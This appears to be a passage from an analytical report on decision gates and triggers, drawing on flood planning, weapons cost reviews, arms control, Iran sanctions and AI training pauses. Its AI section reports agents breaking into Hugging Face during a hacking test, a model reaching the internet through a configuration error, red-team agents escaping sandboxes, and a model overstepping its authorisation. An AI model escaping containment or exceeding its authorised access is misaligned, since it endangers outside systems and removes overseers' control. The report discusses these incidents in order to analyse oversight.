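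Planners then list the alternatives, each with its own sell-by date. In a made-up example, the current policy starts to fail after four years. Options A and D would each last a century in any scenario. Option B would last about five years, and option C would last a century in all scenarios but one. B or C may still be a good choice if it is cheap, as long as planners can switch to A or D later.

Some choices rule out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the IJsselmeer rise too, so that water still drains into the sea by gravity, or keep the lake at its present level and install much larger pumps. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store extra water for dry summers. A decision about floods would then limit later decisions about drinking water and farming, and a good plan shows this before anyone buys the pumps.

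The plan also needs signposts to monitor and a trigger value for each. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguish signposts that measure a cause, such as sea level, from those that measure a result, such as flood damage. Causes often give an earlier and clearer signal, but results are more likely to convince politicians. Similarly, a contract for missile parts gives earlier warning than a test flight but is weaker evidence of what a rival intends.

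Finally, planners place the gates. For each one, they should specify who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if there is no decision. The last point is easy to overlook. New START's limits, for example, lapsed by default because the two governments had not agreed on a replacement. Governments may still ignore a written rule when the date arrives, but without one it is hard to tell whether they have ignored a gate.

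### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published a plan called Thames Estuary 2100. The agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes the plan as a series of possible pathways with a framework for switching between them.

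The barrier could reach its threshold long before the sea is high enough to flow over it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the barrier has to close more often as the sea rises, and that too many closures leave too little time for maintenance. The barrier may then fail to close when London needs it. Raising the river walls upstream postpones the problem, because the Agency can then let higher tides through. The plan has seven options for the barrier's long-term future.

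Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, report that the plan's main dates were based on a 90 cm rise in water levels by 2100, but its options could handle a rise of up to 2.7 m. Officials monitor ten indicators, review them every five years and reconsider the whole plan every ten.

The first full review changed two of the main dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

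| Step | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, but that more frequent closures suggested raising the upstream walls sooner. An Environment Agency press release attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise. Both accounts can be true if the original plan already allowed for some acceleration. Planners who tracked only the sea level might have left the dates unchanged, which is a good reason to monitor more than one signpost.

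The decision gate for replacing the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, but the replacement date stayed at 2070. That leaves 30 years instead of 20 to design, approve and build the chosen option. The Environment Agency also has to keep the options open until the decision, and its *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* includes safeguarding land for future defences until 2035. Bloemen and colleagues note that this takes political will, because developers want to use the land sooner.

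So far the plan has shown that officials will change dates when the evidence changes, but not that a government will pay for a new barrier on time, which is a much harder test. There is little evidence of that kind anywhere. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers, 167 of which included a case study. Most of the cases concerned water, coasts or farming, and the review has no category for arms control or security. It also cites an assessment of coastal planning that found pathway-like approaches in only 8 of 61 regions.

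In a survey, people working on the Dutch national flood and water programme rated the method 4.6 out of 5 for helping them take long-term goals into account in short-term decisions. This rating measures their opinion of the planning, not whether the plans worked, and Bloemen and several colleagues had themselves worked on the Dutch or London programme.

### The timing rule

A gate has to come early enough for the response to take effect before the threshold. Planners therefore work backwards:

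latest gate = threshold date − (detection time + decision time + implementation time)

Suppose the current policy will fail at month 60. Officials need 3 months to confirm what a signpost shows, 9 months to decide, and 24 months to carry out the decision. The lead time is 36 months, so the gate must open by month 24. Officials must start checking the evidence then to reach a final decision by month 36.

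If the threshold may come as early as month 45, the gate moves to month 9. If the threshold is equally likely to come at any time between months 45 and 75, its average date is still month 60, but a response timed to that average, starting at month 24, has a 50% chance of being too late. Starting at month 12 cuts that chance to 10%, and starting at month 9 removes it.

If the threshold may come at month 30, the latest date for the gate was six months ago. The government must then act immediately, accept the risk of being late, or find a faster response. Preparation can also allow a later gate. If officials write definitions and train inspectors beforehand, and this cuts implementation from 24 months to 12, the gate for a threshold at month 60 moves from month 24 to month 36.

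The rule also applies to the American multiple-warhead tests of August 1968. If a treaty banning them had taken as long to negotiate as SALT I, talks would have had to begin by February 1966. A mutual pause needed little more than an announcement from each side, so its gate was still open in early 1968.

### How much evidence should stop a programme

At a gate, officials can make two mistakes. They can stop something harmless, or proceed with something harmful. If p is the probability of harm, the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) times the cost of stopping wrongly. The expected cost of proceeding is p times the cost of proceeding wrongly. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

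p > cost of stopping wrongly / (cost of stopping wrongly + cost of proceeding wrongly)

If stopping unnecessarily costs 1 and proceeding when harm occurs costs 9, officials should stop when the probability of harm exceeds 10%. At 20%, stopping has an expected cost of 0.8 and proceeding has an expected cost of 1.8. At 5%, stopping has an expected cost of 0.95 and proceeding 0.45, so they should proceed.

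A government that follows this rule will often stop when no harm was coming. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% before officials check the signpost. The signpost reaches its trigger in 80% of cases where harm is coming and in 10% of cases where it isn't. When it reaches the trigger, the chance of harm rises to 0.05 × 0.8/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30%. That is well above 10%, so officials should stop, even though about seven in ten alarms will be false. They should warn people of this beforehand, because anyone who expects every alarm to be right will soon ignore the alarms.

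If the initial chance of harm were only 1%, the same alarm would raise it to about 7%, and officials should proceed whatever the signpost shows. Monitoring the signpost would then not help with this decision unless officials could combine it with other evidence.

Two governments can agree on the chance of harm but disagree about when to stop. If one rates the loss from stopping unnecessarily at 1 and the loss from wrongly going ahead at 9, it will stop when the chance of harm is above 10%. If the other rates them at 4 and 6, it will stop only above 40%. At 25%, the first stops and the second goes ahead. More research into the danger may not settle this kind of dispute, because the governments disagree about the losses. They may have to negotiate the trigger itself, along with compensation for whichever government loses more by stopping.

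Officials can also respond in stages. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend a strong signal if its p-value is below 5%, a moderate one between 5% and 15%, and a weak one up to 25%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if nothing had changed, not the probability of harm. A weak signal can justify cheap preparations, such as a design study, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. But they think governments may need to act on a weak signal when defences take 20 to 30 years to build and the risk of waiting is too great.

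### Waiting for better information

The error-cost rule assumes that officials must choose now, but often they can wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when one of the choices is irreversible. Suppose a dam would be worth 50 but would flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth 80 or 10 if left alone. The valley's expected value is 45, so building looks slightly better. But if a study could reveal the valley's value within a year, the government could wait and build only if the value was low. That would raise the expected value from 50 to 65 (half of 80 plus half of 50), so the government should wait if the delay costs less than 15.

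Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this reasoning to business decisions in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an investment has something like a financial option, which is the right to buy later at a known price. Investing uses up the option, so a project should earn enough to cover the option's value as well as its own costs.

A government that waits for a better agreement may lose the one on offer. Suppose it can accept an agreement worth 60 now, or wait a year for an even chance of one worth 100, with the first agreement still available if the better one doesn't appear. If the window cannot close, waiting is worth 80 on average. If there is a probability q that the window closes and leaves nothing, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − q), which is more than 60 only if q is below 25%. The government therefore needs an estimate of the chance of closure, even a rough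 one, before it turns down the first offer.

The same choice may come up every year. With a 20% annual risk of closure, a government that keeps waiting for the better agreement gets it two times out of three and otherwise gets nothing. Its average result is about 67, still better than 60, but many governments would prefer the certain agreement. The calculation also leaves out the value of having a limit in force during the years of waiting.

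Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo, although it is sometimes read as a general case for delay. A government can usually withdraw from a test ban and test later, but nobody can undo a successful test. Signing may therefore keep more options open than waiting. In the example, suppose signing now prevents closure and leaves a 40% chance of improving the agreement if better terms become possible. Signing is then worth 68 (60 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40), and waiting is better only if the chance of closure is below 15%. But a weak agreement can reduce the pressure for a stronger one, in which case the chance of improving it may be close to zero.

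Real decisions involve many more branches than this. Bloemen and colleagues found that Dutch planners often considered a full analysis of such options too complex. A short calculation can still show which assumption matters most, which here is the risk that the window closes.

### Scheduled and triggered gates

A gate can be scheduled for a fixed date, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1995 decision on extension, or triggered when a signpost reaches a set value. The ABM Treaty's "supreme interests" clause was a loose version of a triggered gate, since each party judged for itself whether events justified leaving.

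Scheduled gates are useful when signposts are unreliable or the parties distrust each other's data, because nobody can dispute the date. But if officials check a signpost only once a year, they may learn of a change up to 12 months late. In the earlier example, that delay could move the latest gate from month 24 to month 12. Triggered gates can react sooner, but they depend on someone measuring the right thing and reporting it honestly.

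Most long-term plans should have both scheduled reviews and triggers. London's plan has regular reviews, and its dates can change if the indicators do. The Dutch review their regional strategies every six years and consider whether to revise their flood safety standards every twelve. A scheduled review can also catch a bad trigger, since it gives officials a chance to check whether they are still monitoring the right things.

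Companies use a different kind of gate when they develop products. In the stage-gate method, which Robert Cooper created in the 1980s, a project goes through stages such as a preliminary study, a business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage, senior managers compare the results so far with written criteria and decide whether to fund the next stage, cancel the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Early stages are cheap, so the company can drop bad ideas before spending much on them.

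Suppose a company has ten ideas, two of which would succeed, and each idea costs $20 million to develop. Developing all ten would cost $200 million. If a $1 million study of each idea weeds out six of the eight bad ones and keeps both good ones, the total falls to $90 million.

The timing of a stage-gate review depends mainly on the project's own progress, so managers can usually delay it if testing takes longer than planned. A government cannot delay the closing of a policy window, so its gates must follow the outside threshold even if its own preparations are late. A company can also cancel a product and put the money into another one, but a city always needs flood protection, so it has to switch to another form of it when its current defences are about to fail.

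A company's gate is effective because its managers also control the project's money, and the project stops unless they approve the next payment. A gate on a weapons programme would be stronger if officials had to confirm that the conditions were met before the next test was funded. This is harder to arrange in an agreement between governments, because no single body pays for every country's programme. Each government would need its own funding gate, and the others would need a way to check that it was working.

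### Unclear signposts

The method depends on people agreeing on what a signpost means. Dutch planners had to suspend work on thresholds for freshwater supply because the policy goals were too imprecise to show when the current measures would fail. Even with a precise goal, people may disagree about whether a signpost has been reached. If a gate had depended on the Soviets testing independently aimed warheads, the Pentagon would have considered the condition met and the CIA would not, because they interpreted the SS-9 tests differently.

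A signpost may also measure only one of several dangers. Researchers who modelled the Afsluitdijk, a 32 km dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea, found that the average rate of sea-level rise would show when the sea was rising dangerously fast, but would barely show whether storms were becoming more dangerous, which could also make the dam unsafe. A measure based on the highest water levels could detect both.

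A rival government that knows the trigger can stay just below it or hide the evidence. Flood engineers do not have this problem, because the sea does not react to their plans. Keeping the trigger secret makes evasion harder, but a secret trigger cannot deter the rival, and the partners in an agreement cannot check that everyone is applying the same rule. It may be better to monitor several activities that would be hard to hide all at once.

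Even people who support a plan change their behaviour in response to it. Bloemen and colleagues give the example of farmers who may hesitate to expand until the government decides whether to supply more water. This uncertainty can be useful if it discourages farmers from relying on water that may never come, but it is harmful if it prevents investments that everyone needs.

### False alarms and late alarms

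Natural variation can hide a real change for a long time. Dutch researchers found that even with rapid climate change, it could take three or four decades to detect a change in the highest river flows with statistical confidence. Average summer flow is easier to track and may give earlier warning, because the climate scenario that lowers it also raises winter peaks. But this works only as long as the two change together.

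Researchers in New Zealand tried to design a better warning for coastal flooding at six sites. They defined an early signal, a trigger and a threshold, each reached when water rises to a set level five times in ten years. The early signal uses the lowest level, which now has an 18% chance of occurring in a given year. The trigger uses a higher level with a 5% chance, and the threshold uses the highest, with a 1% chance. In their median projection, the ten-year period begins in 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold.

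The possible dates overlapped, so that much warning was not guaranteed. The researchers had high confidence (80%) that the early signal would come before the threshold, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger would. They also found it hard to choose a warning that would almost certainly come in time without the risk of it coming decades too early. Unless planners find a better signpost, moving the trigger to make a late warning less likely makes a premature one more likely, and vice versa.

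Counting the floods also takes time. In the median projection, officials might not see the fifth flood of the trigger period until about 2053, leaving roughly a year before the start of the period in which flooding reaches the threshold. The timing rule should therefore include all the time needed to recognise a signal, which can be much longer than it takes to read an instrument.

The New Zealand warning signals did not transfer well to every other coast. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides matter more than storms, the signals were already occurring and the threshold would follow sooner. Arms control has far fewer cases to learn from, so a warning that worked for one weapon may give too little time with another.

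### Thresholds that give no warning

Bloemen and colleagues think pathways work best when conditions change gradually, as sea level does. A scientific breakthrough may come without a gradual trend leading up to it. Judging by American progress in 1950, for example, the hydrogen bomb would have seemed far away, but Teller and Ulam found their design early the next year.

If a threshold arrives without warning at a constant rate of 0.20 a year, there is a 45% chance that it will arrive during a three-year lead time (1 − e^(−0.6)). Better monitoring will not help, because there is nothing to detect beforehand. Cutting the lead time to one year reduces the chance to 18%, so drafting an agreement and training inspectors in advance may be worth more than adding another signpost.

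If a policy is meant to prevent an event, that event can't be its trigger, even if the lead time is short. A gate for banning the hydrogen bomb, like the one Vannevar Bush's proposal would have provided, had to come before the Mike test, when the evidence that the bomb would work was still incomplete.

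## Whether go/no-go gates hold when the date arrives

A gate can fail even when it comes at the right time, because the people in charge may go ahead without meeting the plan's conditions. Sometimes they are right to do so, since a plan written years earlier can be wrong. But they may also be unwilling to give up something they chose or paid for.

### Escalating commitment

Psychologists call the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". In the best-known experiment on it, reported in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students each played a company's finance chief. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest were told that someone else had chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.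 Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the chosen division about $13 million, while the other groups gave it about $9 million.

Staw (1981) suggested in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* how this can become a cycle. After a setback, people can often recoup their losses by committing more to the same course. If that fails too, they have more to recoup.

Later experiments only partly support the original finding. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation, because participants invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. FORRT's public register of replications also lists a mixed result from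 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

Holding people accountable for how they decide is a popular remedy, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate its effect. Having another use for the money may work better. In an experiment with 100 students, McCain (1986) found that investment in a failing course of action rose at first and then fell, and that alternative investments limited the rise.

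The experiments are therefore weak evidence that officials will ignore a gate. Governments also have reasons to continue that the students lacked, such as contractors' jobs and the lower cost of finishing a half-built weapon.

### Cost overruns in American weapons programmes

Since 1982, the Nunn-McCurdy Act has served as a gate for US weapons programmes whose costs rise too far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that a programme has a "critical breach" when its cost per unit rises at least 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original one. Since 2009, the defence secretary has had to end such a programme unless he certifies within 60 days that, among other things, it is essential to national security and the new cost estimate is reasonable.

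There were 24 critical Nunn-McCurdy breaches from 2007 to 2015. The Congressional Research Service names only three programmes from that period that the Pentagon cancelled after such a breach: an armed scout helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a military radio. A later count, in the service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), gives 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012.

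POGO, a watchdog group, counts four terminations among 37 programmes, but 37 is the number of breaches, and some programmes had more than one. Thirteen of the breaches were smaller ones that do not require the Pentagon to consider cancellation. One of the four terminations also dates from 2001. However, both counts leave out programmes that ended by another route. For example, the Marine Corps' amphibious fighting vehicle breached the limits in 2010, and the defence secretary cancelled it in January 2011 in a round of budget cuts.

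This gate usually comes late. Senator John Tower made that criticism during the original debate, comparing the law to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Twenty of the 37 breaches occurred after production had begun, when much of the money had been spent. It can take 255 days from when a manager suspects a critical breach to when the Pentagon certifies the programme.

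The trigger is a number that managers can influence. According to a media report that the Congressional Research Service cites, the manager of one helicopter programme cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. The trigger can also produce a false alarm. When the Pentagon halved its order for a small bomb, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the programme's fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and caused a breach below the critical level.

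### The decision to continue Sentinel

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of Sentinel, the land-based nuclear missile meant to replace Minuteman III, had risen enough to count as a critical breach. By July the estimate was $140.9 billion, 81% more than in September 2020. William LaPlante, the under secretary of defense responsible for buying weapons, certified that Sentinel was essential and that no cheaper alternative would be good enough. But he withdrew Milestone B, the approval that had let it enter full development, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme.

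LaPlante took office in 2022, after the original approval, and had no earlier choice of his own to defend, so the kind of personal responsibility Staw studied does not explain his decision. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon wanted to keep land-based missiles and saw no other way to do so. The law also let the official who approved each phase of Sentinel decide whether it should continue.

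Defenders can reply that such reviews are useful even if they seldom end a programme. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2026 that the breach had given the Air Force a chance to fix Sentinel's design tools, performance requirements and launch facilities. So far the results are mixed. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that the software design was still unfinished and that the first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) promised a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026, but in September Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* said the new cost figures were not ready.

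The wider record is also mixed. Breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–10 to about two a year in 2011–15, but the Congressional Research Service notes that few analysts credit the law. Tighter budgets and fewer new programmes may also have helped. An earlier GAO study found that 18 of the 47 programmes with a breach had more than one, so the first review often did not prevent another overrun. Most of those breaches came before Congress strengthened the law in 2009.

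Whether improving a program counts as success depends on the gate's purpose. A better-run Sentinel is a good result if Congress wants cheaper missiles, but a review that helps engineers finish a dangerous weapon has failed if the gate was meant to keep that weapon from being built.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

NATO's "dual-track" decision of December 1979 was a conditional pathway between states. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in five European countries, starting in late 1983, and offered talks in the meantime on limiting such missiles. NATO chose that date largely because the American missiles would not be ready earlier.

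Formal talks opened in November 1981. Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their SS-20s and older missiles of similar range, and they refused. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II, the faster of its two new missiles. Both governments rejected the plan.

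Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of people protested against the deployment. West Germany's Social Democrats turned against it too, although their own chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had helped bring it about. NATO still kept to its date. On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament voted to accept the missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The Dutch government added its own gate in June 1984, when it said it would accept its 48 missiles unless the Soviet Union stopped adding SS-20s to the 378 already in place. By the deadline, 1 November 1985, there were 441, and the Dutch agreed to take the missiles. The condition was easy to check because the United States could count SS-20 bases from satellites.

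Gottemoeller, who later led the American side in the New START talks, argues in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that the dual-track decision worked. She thinks the Soviets agreed to the INF Treaty because the new missiles could hit command centres in Moscow without warning. Mikhail Gorbachev's memoirs support this, since he compared the Pershing II to a pistol at his country's head. The deployment also gave the United States something to trade. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

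The case against is that carrying out the threat stopped the talks for almost 16 months, while the Soviets kept adding SS-20s. Talks resumed in March 1985, just as Gorbachev came to power. For a time he refused to sign unless Reagan also limited his planned missile defences in space, dropping that condition only in February 1987. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that Gorbachev's new approach to security mattered more to the outcome than NATO's show of strength.

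Both explanations are probably partly right. The missiles gave Gorbachev a reason to want a treaty, but his predecessors had faced the same missiles and walked out. An agreement in 1984 was unlikely even without the deployment, because two ailing leaders, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, ran the Soviet Union in turn that year. Carrying out the threat delayed the talks, but it may not have delayed the treaty much, and it probably improved the terms for NATO.

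The delay was also tolerable because the policy could still work after deployment. The two sides wanted to remove missiles, which they could do as well in 1988 as in 1983. If the aim had been to prevent a new weapon from being invented, NATO would have defeated that aim by using the weapon as a threat.

### The clause that restored sanctions on Iran

The other parties to the 2015 agreement with Iran wanted to lift United Nations sanctions without losing the power to restore them. The Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Under those rules, Russia or China could have vetoed their return even if Iran had broken the agreement.

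The negotiators prevented any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions on Iran by making their return the default. If a party to the agreement formally complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Without such a resolution, they would return automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution.

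Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and reopened talks with the United States. They did not think Iran had done enough. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and on 28 September the sanctions returned. The three governments' power to restore sanctions would have expired on 18 October.

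A gate with an automatic result still needs a clear rule about who can trigger it. The clause had not worked for the United States in 2020. Donald Trump's administration claimed it could still make the complaint, although it had left the agreement two years earlier. Most Council members disagreed and disregarded the complaint.

In 2025, the snapback clause legally restored UN sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China called them invalid. The clause could not make every government enforce the sanctions, and it did not get inspectors into the bombed enrichment sites.

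### AI companies' pauses

Companies building advanced AI have set their own gates. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception weakens the gate considerably, because a company is also most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. The company's concern is still understandable, because if it stops alone, a less careful rival may get ahead and the danger may be no smaller.

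The revised policy relies more on published goals. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to match outside experts at finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reported reaching it in October, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a stated test, but its text did not make training depend on the result, and Anthropic assessed the result itself.

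In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses before restarting.

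OpenAI published its full explanation only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

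Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release limits what customers can do with a model, but it does not prevent accidents inside the company, where both of OpenAI's incidents began.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, this time without a preceding incident. The company would begin training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait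 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the six to 12 months that he sees between American and Chinese models.

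He also described the delays as costly, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected worse, or they may value a reputation for caution. One rise in the share price does not show how they would react to a year-long pause.

### Defaults and overrides

| Gate | Who decides | Default | Can others observe the condition? | What stopping costs the decider | Result |
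|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 2024 | A Pentagon official | Programme ends | Cost: yes. Need for the missile: no | A missile the Pentagon considers essential | Continued |
| NATO missiles, 1983 | Allied governments | Deployment | Yes | Bargaining power | Deployed |
| Iran sanctions, 2025 | Three European governments, then the Security Council | Sanctions return | Partly | The power to restore sanctions | Restored |
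| OpenAI training, September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused until OpenAI restarts it | Escape: partly. Readiness to restart: no | 11 days of training | Paused, then resumed |
| Anthropic training, January 2027 | Anthropic | Training begins | No | Six weeks so far, perhaps more | Not yet known |

A gate's default outcome matters only if it is hard to override. By law, both Sentinel and the relief from sanctions on Iran would end unless someone acted. One official could keep Sentinel going by signing a certificate, but keeping the sanctions lifted required nine votes and no veto.

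NATO and the three European governments did what their plans required, but they were carrying out threats against others. Sentinel's gate was a harder test because it could have made the Pentagon give up its own missile. OpenAI did stop its own work, but only briefly and after an incident it could hardly ignore.

In several cases the condition that started the review was clearer than the one that ended it. Anyone can check whether a missile's cost has risen by 25%, but whether the missile is "essential to national security" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI was likewise responding to a definite incident in September, but it decided for itself when its defences were good enough.

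The loss from stopping matters most when the decider would bear only part of the harm from going ahead. Suppose stopping unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 and going ahead wrongly causes society a loss of 9. By the error-cost rule, society should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. A company that bears the whole loss from stopping but only a third of the harm will stop only above 25% (1/(1 + 3)). If stopping while a rival continues would let the rival overtake it, doubling the company's loss from stopping, the threshold rises to 40% (2/(2 + 3)).

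These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show which feature matters most, but they suggest that a gate is weaker when whoever runs the programme also judges whether it may continue. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He proposes giving regulators the power to block training as well as releases. Regulators would not lose sales by blocking a model, but they would need enough access to the company's systems to judge the danger themselves.

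## How long an agreement on advanced AI would remain possible

A regulator can stop only companies in its own country from training a dangerous model. Stopping their foreign rivals would take an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. Some researchers think governments have only a limited time to reach one. Even a good agreement might later stop working, because its members could no longer respond to a secret violation in time.

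### Why the window may close

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so other governments have a fair chance of noticing it. The proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) depends on this. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

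Better algorithms would make these limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. If the trend continued, it would need about 410 in five years and about 15 in eight, which is below the 16-chip limit. A single discovery can also provide years of such progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years of it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

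Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not exist in 2025. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control who runs it, which is more intrusive. Companies already use their models for some of that research work.

The race to build advanced AI may intensify suddenly. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that human-level AI may at some point become mainly an engineering problem, which a government could solve within a few years by spending heavily, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. They call this period the "runway". Before it, a government has little to gain by abandoning cooperation. Once leaders believe, even mistakenly, that they have reached it, each has a reason to start a crash programme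 at once, because the other side could do the same. In 1983, for example, the American defence research agency DARPA began a ten-year AI programme at about $100 million a year, when the science was still far too primitive.

Levin and Maas saw little sign of a runway in 2020, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year. That evidence is out of date, because technology companies together now spend more on AI data centres than the roughly $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas expected a national sprint to cost. A government can no longer treat a lack of large investment as a sign that human-level AI is far off, though the spending does not prove that it is near, since investors can be wrong.

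*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a bargain that is available only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. If the value of power rises with the square root of a country's share, so that full control is worth 10 and a 20% share about 4.5, a guaranteed 20% share is much better than a 20% chance of full control, which is worth 2 on average. But a country that had already won would lose about 5.5 by accepting a 20% share. Countries are therefore more willing to make the promise while the winner is uncertain, but the winner could still break it, which is the usual problem when power shifts.

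### Gan's model of a mutual pause

These arguments concern the time left to reach an agreement, while Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long one could last. In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower, and both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but each country's computing power doubles every six months. If one of them secretly resumes improving its AI later in the pause, it will advance faster than it could have at the start.

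At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind. To simplify, suppose the gap is 30 units and the follower initially closes it at 5 units a month, one through its own research and four by learning from the leader's advances. At a constant speed, it would catch up in six months. But there is less to learn as the gap narrows, so its learning slows in proportion. The catch-up time is then (30/4) × ln(1 + 4/1), or about 12 months.

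As computing power grows, the time the follower needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two. The leader has that long to discover the breakout and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want to keep the agreement. In the main example, survival is worth 1 point to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split those 4 points equally if both pause or both race. Development subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2.

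| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
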